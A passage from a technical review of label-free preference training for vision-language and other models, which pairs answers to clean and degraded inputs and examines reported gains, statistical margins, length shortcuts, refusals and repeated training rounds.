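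The reported sums are doubtful. Huang and colleagues say they cover all the benchmarks, but the separate gains for the 7B model trained on HiTab quality pairs add up to 13.73 points, not the reported 10.23. Without WikiTQ, they add up to exactly 10.23. The 3B model trained on the same kind of pairs gained 12.90 points on WikiTQ alone, more than its reported total of 10.10.

This control tests whether a wrong answer is more useful when it comes from a degraded image. Even with correct sums, it couldn't measure the label-free effect, because both kinds of pair use the correct answers. A developer without labels doesn't know which answers are wrong, and most label-free pairs may be tied.

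The two kinds of pair also come from different questions. Clean-only pairs require questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong at full size. Quality pairs can also come from questions that it always gets right at full size, as long as it fails at 10%. The wrong answers from small images also tend to be longer, so training on them could affect answer length differently.

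The label-free 7B model trained on HiTab gained a total of 9.02 points, excluding WikiTQ. If the clean-only total of 10.21 also excludes WikiTQ, this rough comparison suggests that label-free training achieved almost as much without using correct answers. That would be a good result for the method, but it wouldn't show that the degraded images caused the gain.

### Pairs from larger and smaller models

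In another comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the 7B model on preference pairs that matched answers from two models of different sizes. Preferring a 32B model's answers to the 7B model's raised WikiTQ accuracy by 4.15 points, but HiTab fell from 67.93% to 67.55% and MathVision fell by 2.99 points. Preferring the 7B model's answers to the 3B model's raised WikiTQ by 0.85 points and lowered MathVision by 2.21. Label-free pairs raised HiTab by 3.98 points and did not lower MathVision accuracy.

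The pairs from the 7B and 3B models are the more relevant control, because the model being trained also wrote the chosen answers. But the 7B model can lower the loss on these pairs by moving away from the 3B model's style without getting better at reading tables, a risk that Curci and colleagues found with fixed pairs of models.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the difference in ability between two models from the difference in quality between two particular answers, which can vary enormously even among pairs from the same two models. The comparison with larger models does not match the methods on either difference. A fairer test would use the same questions for every method and choose pairs with similar differences in quality and length. The experiment shows that degraded images can be a more convenient source of rejected answers than a smaller model, but it does not show why they work.

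### Trials on other models and by other groups

*SMPRO* (Swetha, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from two answers to nine. The model generates three answers from the clean image, three from a copy with 500 steps of diffusion noise and three from a copy with 800 steps. The training loss ranks the three groups in that order but doesn't rank answers within a group. In one example, the model described a cat lying on a suitcase when given the clean image, and on a car seat when given the noisiest copy.

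They trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a 2024 model, with SMPRO and also with SeVa:

| Benchmark | Untrained | SeVa | SMPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (cognition) | 418 | 424.6 | 452 |
| MMBench | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MMStar | 61.7 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 90.7 | 90.4 | 94.6 |
| AI2D | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.9 |

The SeVa column matters most here because a different group tested SeVa on a newer model. The large gain on LLaVA-Bench is gone, and apart from MME no score changed by more than half a point. The gains on LLaVA-1.5 clearly don't carry over automatically to newer models. This doesn't prove that SeVa fails on them, since Swetha and colleagues were presenting a rival method and had little reason to tune SeVa carefully.

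SMPRO's own gains are modest except on MME and LLaVA-Bench. In experiments with a 0.5B model, ranking clean-image answers above a single group of noisy ones gave 238 on MME and 74.2 on LLaVA-Bench, no better than the untrained model's 240 and 74.2. The scores rose only with three groups, to 254 and 74.9. If this isn't chance, the improvement came from the extra level of noise.

A method that reverses SeVa's order also improves LLaVA-1.5. *SHAPE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's answer to the clean input as the rejected one, and uses the model's summary of its answers to several altered copies of the image as the chosen one. Training on these pairs raised the 7B model's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 41.8, which is more than SeVa achieved, and its GQA score from 62.0 to 62.8. This shows that a higher MM-Vet score is weak evidence for SeVa's assumption, but it doesn't refute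 the assumption, because a summary of several answers can be better than any one of them. Almost all the scores that *SHAPE* lists for SeVa match those in SeVa's own paper, so they don't count as a second trial.

The most independent evidence comes from medicine. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of preference training on two medical models. One kind uses a correct reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer from a noisy image as the rejected one. It raised average accuracy on three sets of medical questions by 0.3 points for LLaVA-Med and 2.0 points for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers raised average accuracy by 2.3 and 2.8 points, respectively.

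On image captions, noise pairs lowered the share of statements that contradicted the reference from 19.6% to 11.6% for LLaVA-Med, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 20.4%. But on chest X-ray reports, noise pairs raised that share slightly for both models. Kim and colleagues used correct answers throughout, so their results are more relevant to the rejected half of the pair than to the label-free rule.

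Two further papers do not test the rule. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests its own method, which trains a separate reward model, on models including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *RemoteShield* (2026), which uses satellite and aerial images, scores answers from clean and altered inputs and prefers the highest-scoring one, whichever input it came from. This avoids assuming that the clean input gives the better answer, but requires a way to score answers.

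### How much of a gain could be chance

A test score depends partly on which questions are in the test. For a model with 60% accuracy on 2,000 questions, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{2000}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points in each direction. The margin for the difference between two models is larger, about 3.0 points, if each answers its own set of 2,000 questions.

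Of the 30 label-free changes in VisualDeltas, 13 are gains larger than this kind of margin, while all three losses are within it. These larger gains are on HiTab, VQA and GQA for the 7B model, and on WikiTQ, VQA and GQA for the 3B model.

The trained and untrained models answered the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these don't help show which model is better. The comparison depends on how many questions training fixed (wrong before, right after) and how many it broke. The margin follows from the formula for auditing pairs, with fixed questions replacing wins for the clean input and broken questions replacing wins for the degraded input.

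Suppose training raises accuracy by 2 points on 2,000 questions, a net gain of 40. The margin depends on how many questions changed in total:

| Fixed | Broken | Gain (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 220 | 180 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 420 | 380 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The same gain is convincing in the first row, borderline in the second and could be due to chance in the third. Huang and colleagues report only total scores, so readers can't tell which row the smaller gains resemble. Reporting how many questions were fixed and how many were broken would solve this.

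All three label-free 7B models appear to improve on VQA, but their gains are measured against a single score for the untrained model, 60.00%. If that score was one point too low by chance, all three gains are one point too high. Testing the untrained model several times would reduce this problem.

Neither formula accounts for the randomness of training. A second run with newly sampled answers and a different order of pairs would produce a somewhat different model. VisualDeltas gives two figures for what appears to be the same 3B experiment, 51.45% in one table and 52.20% in another. Repeated runs would show whether differences of that size are normal.

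### A test plan for a new run

A new trial could separate the effect of degraded images from the effect of further training with four kinds of run:

| Run | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free | From the clean image | From the degraded image |
| Reversed | From the degraded image | From the clean image |
| Clean-clean | One of two answers from the clean image, picked by coin toss | The other one |
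| Length-matched | From the clean image | From the degraded image, with equal numbers of longer and shorter chosen answers |

All runs should use the same questions, sampling temperature, number of pairs and training settings. Two answers from the clean image are identical more often than one from the clean image and one from the degraded image, so fewer clean-clean pairs remain after identical answers are dropped. Developers should therefore keep only the questions that have a usable pair in every run. The length-matched run will need fewer pairs, so a fair comparison for it is a run on a random subset of the label-free pairs, with the same number of pairs.

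One control trains on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. If it matters which answer is preferred, the label-free run should do better than this reversed run, as it did in the text experiment with two Llama models. If both runs improve the model equally, the gain doesn't come from preferring the better answer.

Any gain with clean-clean pairs comes from something other than image quality, as with the control suggested for SeVa's flipped images. For example, if the label-free run gains 3 points and the clean-clean run gains 2, only about 1 point is attributable to the degraded images.

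If the gain disappears when the chosen and rejected answers are matched for average length, the model had mostly learned to prefer shorter or longer answers.

Developers should repeat each run about five times, with a new random seed and newly sampled answers each time. If accuracy varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, five repeats of each method are enough to detect a difference of about 1.2 points between two methods. With three repeats of each, the difference would have to be about 1.8 points. Twenty runs at SeVa's 40 minutes each would take about 14 hours on eight GPUs, plus the time to generate answers.

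The evaluation should include at least two datasets that were not used for training or for choosing settings. One should depend on fine visual detail, where the method ought to help. Another should depend mostly on reasoning, as MathVision does, to show whether the method harms it. Tests with exact answers are preferable because writing style may affect the scores given by a grader such as GPT-4.

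To check whether the model has improved without using the image, developers can repeat the test with blank images and require an answer to every question. If accuracy rises from 60% to 64% with the real images and from 35% to 38% with blank ones, up to 3 of the 4 points may come from better guessing.

A stricter version uses two real images for each question, with opposite correct answers. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* uses such pairs of tissue slides for training, but they would also make a good test. The model would get credit for a question only if it answered correctly for both images, so a model that ignores the images and gives the same answer twice would score zero.

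## What else the pairs can teach

DPO can lower its loss by using any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answers may reflect a better reading of the image, but they may also be shorter, be worded more confidently, or contain mistakes that the model makes more often with a sharp image than with a poor one. A higher test score doesn't show which of these differences the model learned.

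Curci and colleagues give a general formula for how well a feature of the writing, such as bullet points, predicts the chosen answer. If it appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and, independently, in a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones, the probability of finding the chosen answer from this feature alone, with guesses for ties, is

$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

They also trained a classifier only on the formatting of answers to school math problems, such as bold text and hash signs. Its AUROC was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing scores 50%. Two answers from a single model probably differ less in style than answers from two different models, but a degraded image can still change how the model writes.

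*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier theory that gives two causes for such shortcuts, both of which persist with unlimited data. The feature may be more common in chosen answers, or it may tend to accompany real quality, so that the model attributes part of that quality to the feature.

### Shorter and longer answers

Both causes are present in VisualDeltas, where the degraded-input answers were longer, especially in informative pairs. Huang and colleagues interpret the model's shorter answers after training as more efficient reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that reads a table easily has less to work out in writing, but the model may merely have learned to prefer short answers. Filtering by correctness doesn't separate the two explanations, because it keeps the pairs in which length differs most.

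HiTab's exact-match grading gives no credit for shorter answers, so the model did get more questions right. It is still unclear whether the model reads tables better or just gives less rambling answers.

SeVa's pattern is harder to interpret, because its models wrote longer answers on the two GPT-4-graded benchmarks where they gained most. Longer answers can contain more correct detail, but GPT-4 also tends to favor length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison in which a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers.

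Zhu and colleagues' examples show both possibilities. In one, the original 13B model misread a gas price as $1.36 a gallon, while the trained model read $3.65 and correctly worked out that $50 buys 13.7 gallons. In another, the original model described a film still as two men in suits. The trained model identified the film as *Casablanca* but wrongly added that Sydney Greenstreet plays Victor Laszlo. Paul Henreid played that role, though Zhu and colleagues call the answer detailed and accurate.

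A small difference in length between preferred and rejected answers can have a large effect. In the two human preference datasets that Park and colleagues used, the preferred answers were on average only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones, but models trained on these datasets with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long. If the average length after training falls outside the range between the preferred and rejected averages, that is therefore a warning sign.

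Developers can also test the effect of length by asking the untrained model for briefer or more detailed answers until they are about as long as the trained model's. If this raises the untrained model's score by nearly as much as training did, the trained model learned little from the pairs beyond length. This test takes one extra evaluation and complements the length-matched training run in the test plan.

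### Removing a shortcut

Park and colleagues add a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(\lvert y_w\rvert - \lvert y_l\rvert)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the usual margin, $\lvert y\rvert$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer that is 60 tokens longer, the term adds 0.6. This lowers the pair's initial weight in training from 0.5 to 0.35, so pairs whose chosen answer is longer count for less. At equal average length, models trained this way won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the loss differently and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance.

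Both corrections are designed for models that write too much. In VisualDeltas the chosen answers are usually the shorter ones, so a positive $\alpha$ would make the problem worse. For example, if the chosen answer is 60 tokens shorter, the push rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Developers would need a negative $\alpha$, which nobody seems to have tried with clean-and-degraded pairs.

Moya and colleagues change the data instead. They add pairs whose two answers have the same content but a different style, and choose the "better" one at random. Averaged over both orders, the loss for such a pair is

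$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss on the pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin is zero, and rises to 0.813 at a margin of 1 or −1. Training on the pair therefore has no effect on a model that is indifferent to the style, and weakens the preference of a model that isn't. In experiments that included language models, carefully selected pairs reduced the reliance on style as much as a larger random selection did. Selecting the pairs on which the current model has the largest margins in either direction takes little computation.

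Clean-and-degraded training produces similar pairs without extra work. When both answers reach the same final result at different lengths, developers can pick the chosen one by coin toss instead of dropping the pair. Suppose half of all pairs are like this, and the chosen answer is shorter in 75% of pairs in each half. After the coin tosses, it is shorter in 62.5% of all pairs. This weakens length as a shortcut without removing it, and the method assumes that the two texts reason equally well.

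A model can learn shortcuts within groups even when the dataset is balanced on average. If a dataset has equal numbers of table and photo pairs, and the chosen answer is shorter in 80% of the table pairs and longer in 80% of the photo pairs, length doesn't predict the chosen answer over the whole dataset. But the model can distinguish tables from photos and learn a separate length rule for each. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes the same weakness in its own method. The method cancels the average style difference, but when a dataset mixes multiple-choice and free-text answers, a difference can remain within each format. Developers should therefore balance length separately for each type of question.

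More variety in the source of the answers also helps somewhat. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models instead of two, without a judge to compare them, the average gain rose for three of four student models, in one case from 0.55 to 1.45 points. The nearest equivalent for degraded inputs is to mix shrinking, blur and noise. This could keep the model from learning the quirks of one degradation, but it won't help with length if all three make the model write longer answers.

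### Refusals to answer

When the model answers "I can't read this" to a tiny image of a table, training rejects that answer for the full-size image. This is correct if the full-size table is legible, but training includes no image for which that answer is right. The pairs therefore fit the rule "don't refuse" as well as they fit "don't refuse when the text is legible".

Suppose the model refuses to answer 2% of questions from clean images and 30% from degraded ones. By the formula above, looking for refusals identifies the chosen answer 64% of the time overall, since most pairs contain no refusals. But when exactly one answer in a pair is a refusal, the refusal is the rejected answer about 95% of the time. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that rejected answers can dominate the DPO update, which would further strengthen what the model learns about avoiding refusals.

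The loss of justified refusals is still a hypothesis, because neither SeVa nor VisualDeltas reports how often its models refused before and after training, and there seems to be no other direct test. The higher accuracy of VisualDeltas models on images at 10% size could come from fewer refusals or from better reading of poor images.

The question matters most to people who can't check the answer. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. None of the models fully and accurately recognized a tube of cortisone cream in a blurred, rotated photo, though sighted people can identify it. When the product is a medicine, it is better for a model to ask for another photo than to confidently give the wrong name.

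*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) provides a ready-made test that shows models scenes in increasingly thick fog and includes the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 7.8 meters, four small models chose that option for 85% to 97% of questions. When it read "I don't know" instead, one of the four chose it for only 53%. A fifth model chose the longer wording for 96% of questions even when the image was clear. Developers should therefore use the same wordings before and after training, and test clear images as well as illegible ones.

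A fall in refusals on illegible images with no matching rise in correct answers is a sign that training has removed justified caution. An example would be refusals dropping from 60% to 20% while the new answers are no better than guesses. Empty replies need their own category. When *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 questions about images without supplying them, the model returned nothing in 79% of cases.

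The simplest remedy is to drop pairs in which only the rejected answer is a refusal. That removes the direct pressure against refusing, but doesn't teach the model when to refuse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows what can happen when uncertain examples are removed from training data. It trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence, but nearly all the examples left after filtering had a target of 95%, and the model reported high confidence whether or not it was right. Without the filter, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

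A better remedy is to add pairs in which the prompt contains an illegible image, a refusal is chosen and a guess is rejected. For tables that developers render themselves, a program can calculate letter height without answer labels. Small letters don't prove that a question is unanswerable, though, since the 7B model answered a third of HiTab's questions correctly at 10% size. Developers should shrink these images further, or use only questions to which the model gives a different answer each time.

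There is good evidence that models can learn to refuse selectively. After the training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Aya-Vision-8B answered as if it could see a missing image 12% of the time, down from 65%, and it wrongly declined only 3.5% of questions with real images. A missing image is easier to recognize than a blurred one, though. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), which also trains models to refuse, is closer to the present problem because about half of its 926 unanswerable questions concern details that are too small or at too low a resolution. Refusals can also make the remaining answers more trustworthy. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), models that could reject corrupted images were almost always right about the ones they still classified.

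### Mistakes that a clean image makes more likely

On HiTab, both answers were wrong in 28% of pairs, and training still favors one of them. Whether this strengthens a mistake depends on where the mistake comes from. To see why, suppose the model keeps one adjustable score for each possible answer to a question. Each chosen answer raises its own score, and each rejected answer lowers its own by the same amount. On average, the first DPO update therefore changes the score of answer $y$ in proportion to

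$$\pi(y \mid \text{clean}) - \pi(y \mid \text{degraded})$$

An answer gains if the clean image makes it more likely than the degraded one does, whether or not the answer is correct. The table shows this for two invented questions. The last column gives the probabilities after an update that adds exactly this difference to each score.

| | From the clean image (%) | From the degraded image (%) | From the clean image, after training (%) |
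|---|---|---|---|
| **Question 1: the model misreads the clean image** | | | |
| Correct answer | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Usual misreading | 70 | 20 | 81 |
| Other answer | 10 | 70 | 4 |
| **Question 2: the model often guesses** | | | |
| Correct answer | 50 | 10 | 67 |
| Plausible guess | 40 | 80 | 24 |
| Other answer | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Both questions have a positive accuracy gap. On the first, the clean image makes the misreading more likely, so training reinforces it and makes the correct answer less likely. On the second, the degraded image makes the guess more likely, so the model learns to avoid it, as intended. A real model uses the same weights for both questions, so good pairs from similar tables might correct the misreading, or the misreading might spread to those tables.

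He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed a similar effect in label-free reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 math problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confident answers. In 22 cases, the model's main answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Rewarding confidence entrenches errors more directly than using clean-and-degraded pairs, which also depend on how the degraded image changes the answer.

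Huang and colleagues warn that VisualDeltas "may amplify existing biases in the pretrained model if applied without care" and shouldn't replace human oversight where the stakes are high. They don't test for this amplification, but developers can with a few hundred labeled questions. Before training, developers would show the model the clean image, sample perhaps 16 answers to each question, and note where the most common answer is wrong. If that wrong answer becomes more common after training, training on the pairs has reinforced the error, even if overall accuracy has risen.

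Correct answers are the most reliable remedy. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own majority answers improved at first, then quickly got worse. When the experimenters excluded the wrong majority answers, performance stayed stable. Developers with a limited budget for labels could spend it on the types of table where the test reveals entrenched misreadings.

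### Repeated rounds

SeVa and VisualDeltas train once, but the improved model could answer the questions again to produce new pairs for another round. After training on HiTab, the 7B model's accuracy gap was still about 35 points on HiTab, but on WikiTQ it had shrunk from 26 points to 19. New pairs would therefore still contain a contrast, though a weaker one for some questions. The gap doesn't show whether training has reinforced the model's mistakes.

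Evidence on repeated rounds comes from other kinds of label-free training on text. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran five rounds in which Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 questions and was then fine-tuned on its answers. Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But when they corrected the model's initial overconfidence before training, its average confidence ended up 4.9 points above its accuracy. Among the 20% of answers it was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

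The cause was mostly in the details of training. A model trained on exact samples of its own answers doesn't change on average, because each answer appears in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. Sumit and colleagues had trained on every answer twice, which pulled the model toward the particular answers sampled. They had also cut off the least likely tokens during sampling, which made the training answers more predictable than the model's answers would be without the cutoff. With a single pass through the answers, confidence ended 1.7 points below accuracy instead of 4.9 above. In another run, combining a single pass with sampling without the cutoff kept the randomness of the model's answers constant over the rounds.

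Unlike imitation, DPO uses rejected answers, which push the model away from its starting point even when sampling is exact. Training for one pass per round and sampling fresh answers each time are still easy precautions. A low sampling temperature helps isolate the effect of the image but makes the chosen answers more predictable. Keeping only the most confident answers may be a mistake. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, this left confidence 4.6 points too high, while keeping a random half left it about right.

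Developers can also correct confidence afterward by adjusting the temperature until the model's average uncertainty on unlabeled questions matches that of the original, calibrated model. For all but one of the training variants Sumit and colleagues tried, this worked nearly as well as a correction fitted to the right answers. The temperature adjustment still requires labels once, to calibrate the original model, and it doesn't correct wrong answers.

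Accuracy can collapse when the training signal is stronger. He et al. rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Later, it agreed with itself more and more often while its accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. SeVa's single round has only about 60 updates, although updates in the two methods aren't equivalent. Runs on 128 or fewer problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while those on 512 or more did not. Small datasets may be safer, but SeVa's benefit grew with the number of questions.

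Checks that don't depend on the model's confidence are more promising for longer training. On arithmetic puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions, and it kept improving. For tables, a program could test whether the figures a model reads from a column add up to the printed total.

Falling accuracy in the training answers gives early warning of a drop in performance. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, this accuracy declined steadily before performance dropped. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had a model build training answers for harder problems from its solutions to easier ones. For tasks in Bash, a command language, 90.6% of these answers were correct in the first round and 80.6% in the third, though the problems also grew larger. Developers who repeat clean-and-degraded training should therefore grade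 the model's clean-input answers to the same few hundred labeled questions after every round, and stop when accuracy falls or the most confident answers become less reliable, even if the DPO loss is still improving.

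## Text, long documents, video and audio

Methods for text change what the prompt asks for, because developers can't blur a sentence the way they blur a photo. Methods for long documents, video and audio change how much material the model receives or how clear it is. The reason to expect a worse answer differs in each case, and so do the ways that expectation can be wrong.

### Answers to a different question

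*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) starts from an instruction written by a person. A language model answers it, then writes a related instruction that asks for something else and answers that one too. The second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original instruction. For example, if the original instruction asks at what temperature water boils in Denver and the related one asks about sea level, the rejected answer is "100°C", which is correct at sea level but wrong for Denver.

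Here the model succeeds at a different task, rather than failing at the original one as it does when given a tiny table. The rejected answer can therefore be fluent and confident, without the refusals and rambling that illegible images produce. The rule fails when the two questions share an answer. For example, the answer to both "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 93 prime?" is no. To try to prevent this, the prompt specifies that the answer should not suit the original instruction.

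Wang and colleagues use the pairs to train a model that judges other models' answers. The pairs suit this purpose because a judge has to detect answers that don't address the question. A model trained to answer questions might gain less from them, since it would rarely answer the wrong question.

Mixtral, an open model, wrote the answers for 20,582 instructions. For each pair, the current judge (Mixtral in the first round) wrote 15 judgments. The program kept one that agreed with the rule, or dropped the pair if none did, and trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgments it kept. The method is not strictly label-free, because a model helps decide which pairs to keep. The filter is also lenient. If the rule is wrong about a pair and each judgment has only a 10% chance of agreeing with it, at least one of the 15 will still agree 79% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{15}$).

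Over five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, rose from 75.4 to 88.3. Training on human ratings reached 87.0 at best. Agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.9%, so the gain depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues also tried asking for a bad answer to the original instruction instead of altering the instruction. This gave 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions.

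### Prompts that ask for the opposite

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer the same request under two opposed descriptions, such as "harmless" and "harmful", placed just before its reply. It treats the answer to the prompt encouraging the desired trait as the preferred one. The two prompts are otherwise worded as similarly as possible, so the answers differ mainly in that trait. STIC controlled the wording of its misleading prompts less closely.

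Opposed prompts remove no information, so a model told to be unhelpful could still write the helpful answer, whereas a model given an illegible table can't report the figures. Pairs made with opposed prompts can therefore strengthen behavior that the model already produces on request, such as politeness or thoroughness, but are less suited to teaching it to read a table.

The rule also depends on the model following both prompts. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the answer meant to be better can turn out worse because of the model's limited understanding and random sampling, and adds a score from the model itself. Safety training could also make the rule fail, because a model that refuses a dangerous request under both prompts may produce two equally good refusals. RLCD avoids this by starting from LLaMA models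 without such training.

Yang and colleagues trained a preference model on the pairs and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. They also compared the preference model with 2,000 human judgments. When the pairs came from the 7B LLaMA model, it matched the human judgments on 64.4% of comparisons about helpfulness but only 52.4% about harmlessness, barely better than chance. These figures don't show how often the rule ranked its own pairs correctly, because the human judgments were about other answers. Human raters still found the final model less harmful than the original. On a scale from 1 to 8, the final model averaged 5.44 and the original 3.56.

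It is less clear that the rejected answers made RLCD's model less harmful. Human raters gave it 4.51 for harmlessness, and gave 4.49 to a model trained only to imitate the chosen answers. RLCD's model scored much higher on helpfulness, 5.73 against 3.27.

Yang and colleagues also compared the fixed rule with a judge by keeping the same pairs but having the model that wrote the answers decide which was better. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the results of the fixed rule in 86.0% of comparisons on harmlessness and 88.8% on story outlines. With the 30B model, this fell to 54.6% and 36.4%. The fixed rule is most useful when the available judge is weak. Both LLaMA models date from 2023, and current models are much better judges, so the rule has probably lost some of its advantage for text.

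### Long documents

In *LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model answers a question twice, once from a short extract and once from the full document. The answer from the extract is chosen as the preferred one, because a model used to short texts may fail to find the relevant passage among 100,000 tokens. The extract therefore serves as the clean input, although the full document is undamaged and contains more information.

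The procedure needs no other model:

1. Take a document of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and pick a random extract of up to 32,000.
2. Have the model write a question about the extract.
3. Have it answer from the extract (chosen) and from the whole document (rejected).
4. Train it on both answers, with the whole document in the prompt.

Writing the question from the extract makes it likely that the extract contains the answer, but the rest of the document can change that answer. A company report may give a profit figure in one chapter and correct it in a later one, or a character who is alive in the extract may die before the end of the novel. The answer to "What is the main argument?" also differs between a chapter and the whole book. In such cases the model can answer better from the full document, but the rule trains it to ignore what comes later. An auditor would have to search the whole document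 to find these pairs, which takes far longer than checking a table.

LongPO also changes the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO measures change against the reference model's behavior on the full document, which is exactly the behavior that needs to improve. LongPO measures it against the reference model's behavior on the extract:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{long}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{short}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{long}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{short}})}\right)$$

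Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −20 given the extract and −30 given the full document, while the rejected answer has −30 and −22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin starts at $0.1 \times (-10 - 8) = -1.8$ instead of zero, so the initial gradient weight is 0.86, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Training therefore starts by giving the most weight to pairs where the full document shifts the model's preference furthest toward the rejected answer. The term $Z$ still cancels because both answers share the same extract and document.

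The table shows results for Mistral-7B, which was built for texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The ∞Bench tasks use books and other texts of more than 100,000 tokens, and RULER includes tasks such as finding a hidden sentence.

| Training | ∞Bench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 66.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 30.0 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 |
| LongPO | 39.3 | 86.1 |

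Imitating the chosen answers produced nearly two thirds of LongPO's gain on ∞Bench. Imitation is more useful here than in SeVa and VisualDeltas because the model must learn to answer questions from the full document that it could previously answer only from the extract.

Ordinary DPO did worse than imitation, so the preference pairs were not enough by themselves. Chen and colleagues attribute LongPO's advantage to the changed reference. LongPO also trains the model to predict the documents' text, and removing that part lowered the long-document results considerably, so some of the gain comes from training on long texts. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with short questions, stayed about the same (59.2 before and 60.0 after).

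LongPO is the closest of these methods to label-free training. The model wrote its own questions, and the only filter removed censored and repetitive answers.

### Video

*Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to video. The chosen answer comes from the frames that a question is about, and the rejected answer comes from either a random subset of those frames or other parts of the video.

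Both kinds of rejected answer can be good. Neighboring frames are often nearly identical, so a subset may contain everything needed to answer the question. In a recorded lecture, the supposedly irrelevant part may show the same slide as the relevant part. More frames also don't always help. LongVA-7B, one of the two models in the experiments, did worse on the MLVU benchmark with 128 frames than with 64.

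Two other models help to build the pairs. CogVLM2 describes each frame, and GPT-4o-mini writes questions from the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini then removes pairs in which the rejected answer is better, the chosen answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. The method needs no human labels, but this filter means that it isn't label-free. Li and colleagues tested LongVA with and without the filter:

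| Training | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 52.7 | 58.9 | 53.9 |
| Preference pairs without the filter | 52.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
| Preference pairs with the filter | 54.2 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

The average gain was 1.2 points without the filter and 2.8 with it, so more than half of the improvement depended on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Training on the unfiltered pairs worked about as well as imitating the chosen answers from the filtered set. Video-MME has 2,700 questions, so a one-point gain on it could easily be chance.

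An equal mix of rejected answers from incomplete clips and from irrelevant clips worked best. On MLVU, training with only incomplete clips scored 58.7 and with only irrelevant clips 58.5, both slightly below the untrained model. Each mixture seems to have been run only once, so the apparent benefit of combining them needs confirmation.

One example also shows how such training might affect refusals. When asked how much sales had risen at certain Dunkin' Donuts shops, LongVA replied before training that the video gave no figure. After training, it correctly answered 29%. Irrelevant clips probably produce many replies like the first one, so training on video also risks removing justified refusals.

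### Sound and speech

For sound, the clean input is the original recording, and developers can degrade it by adding noise, removing a band of frequencies or playing it backward. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) found that these three changes worked best for training Qwen2-Audio. Accuracy rose by 14.0 percentage points on the DCASE 2025 questions and by 27.4 on a test of whether a particular sound is present.

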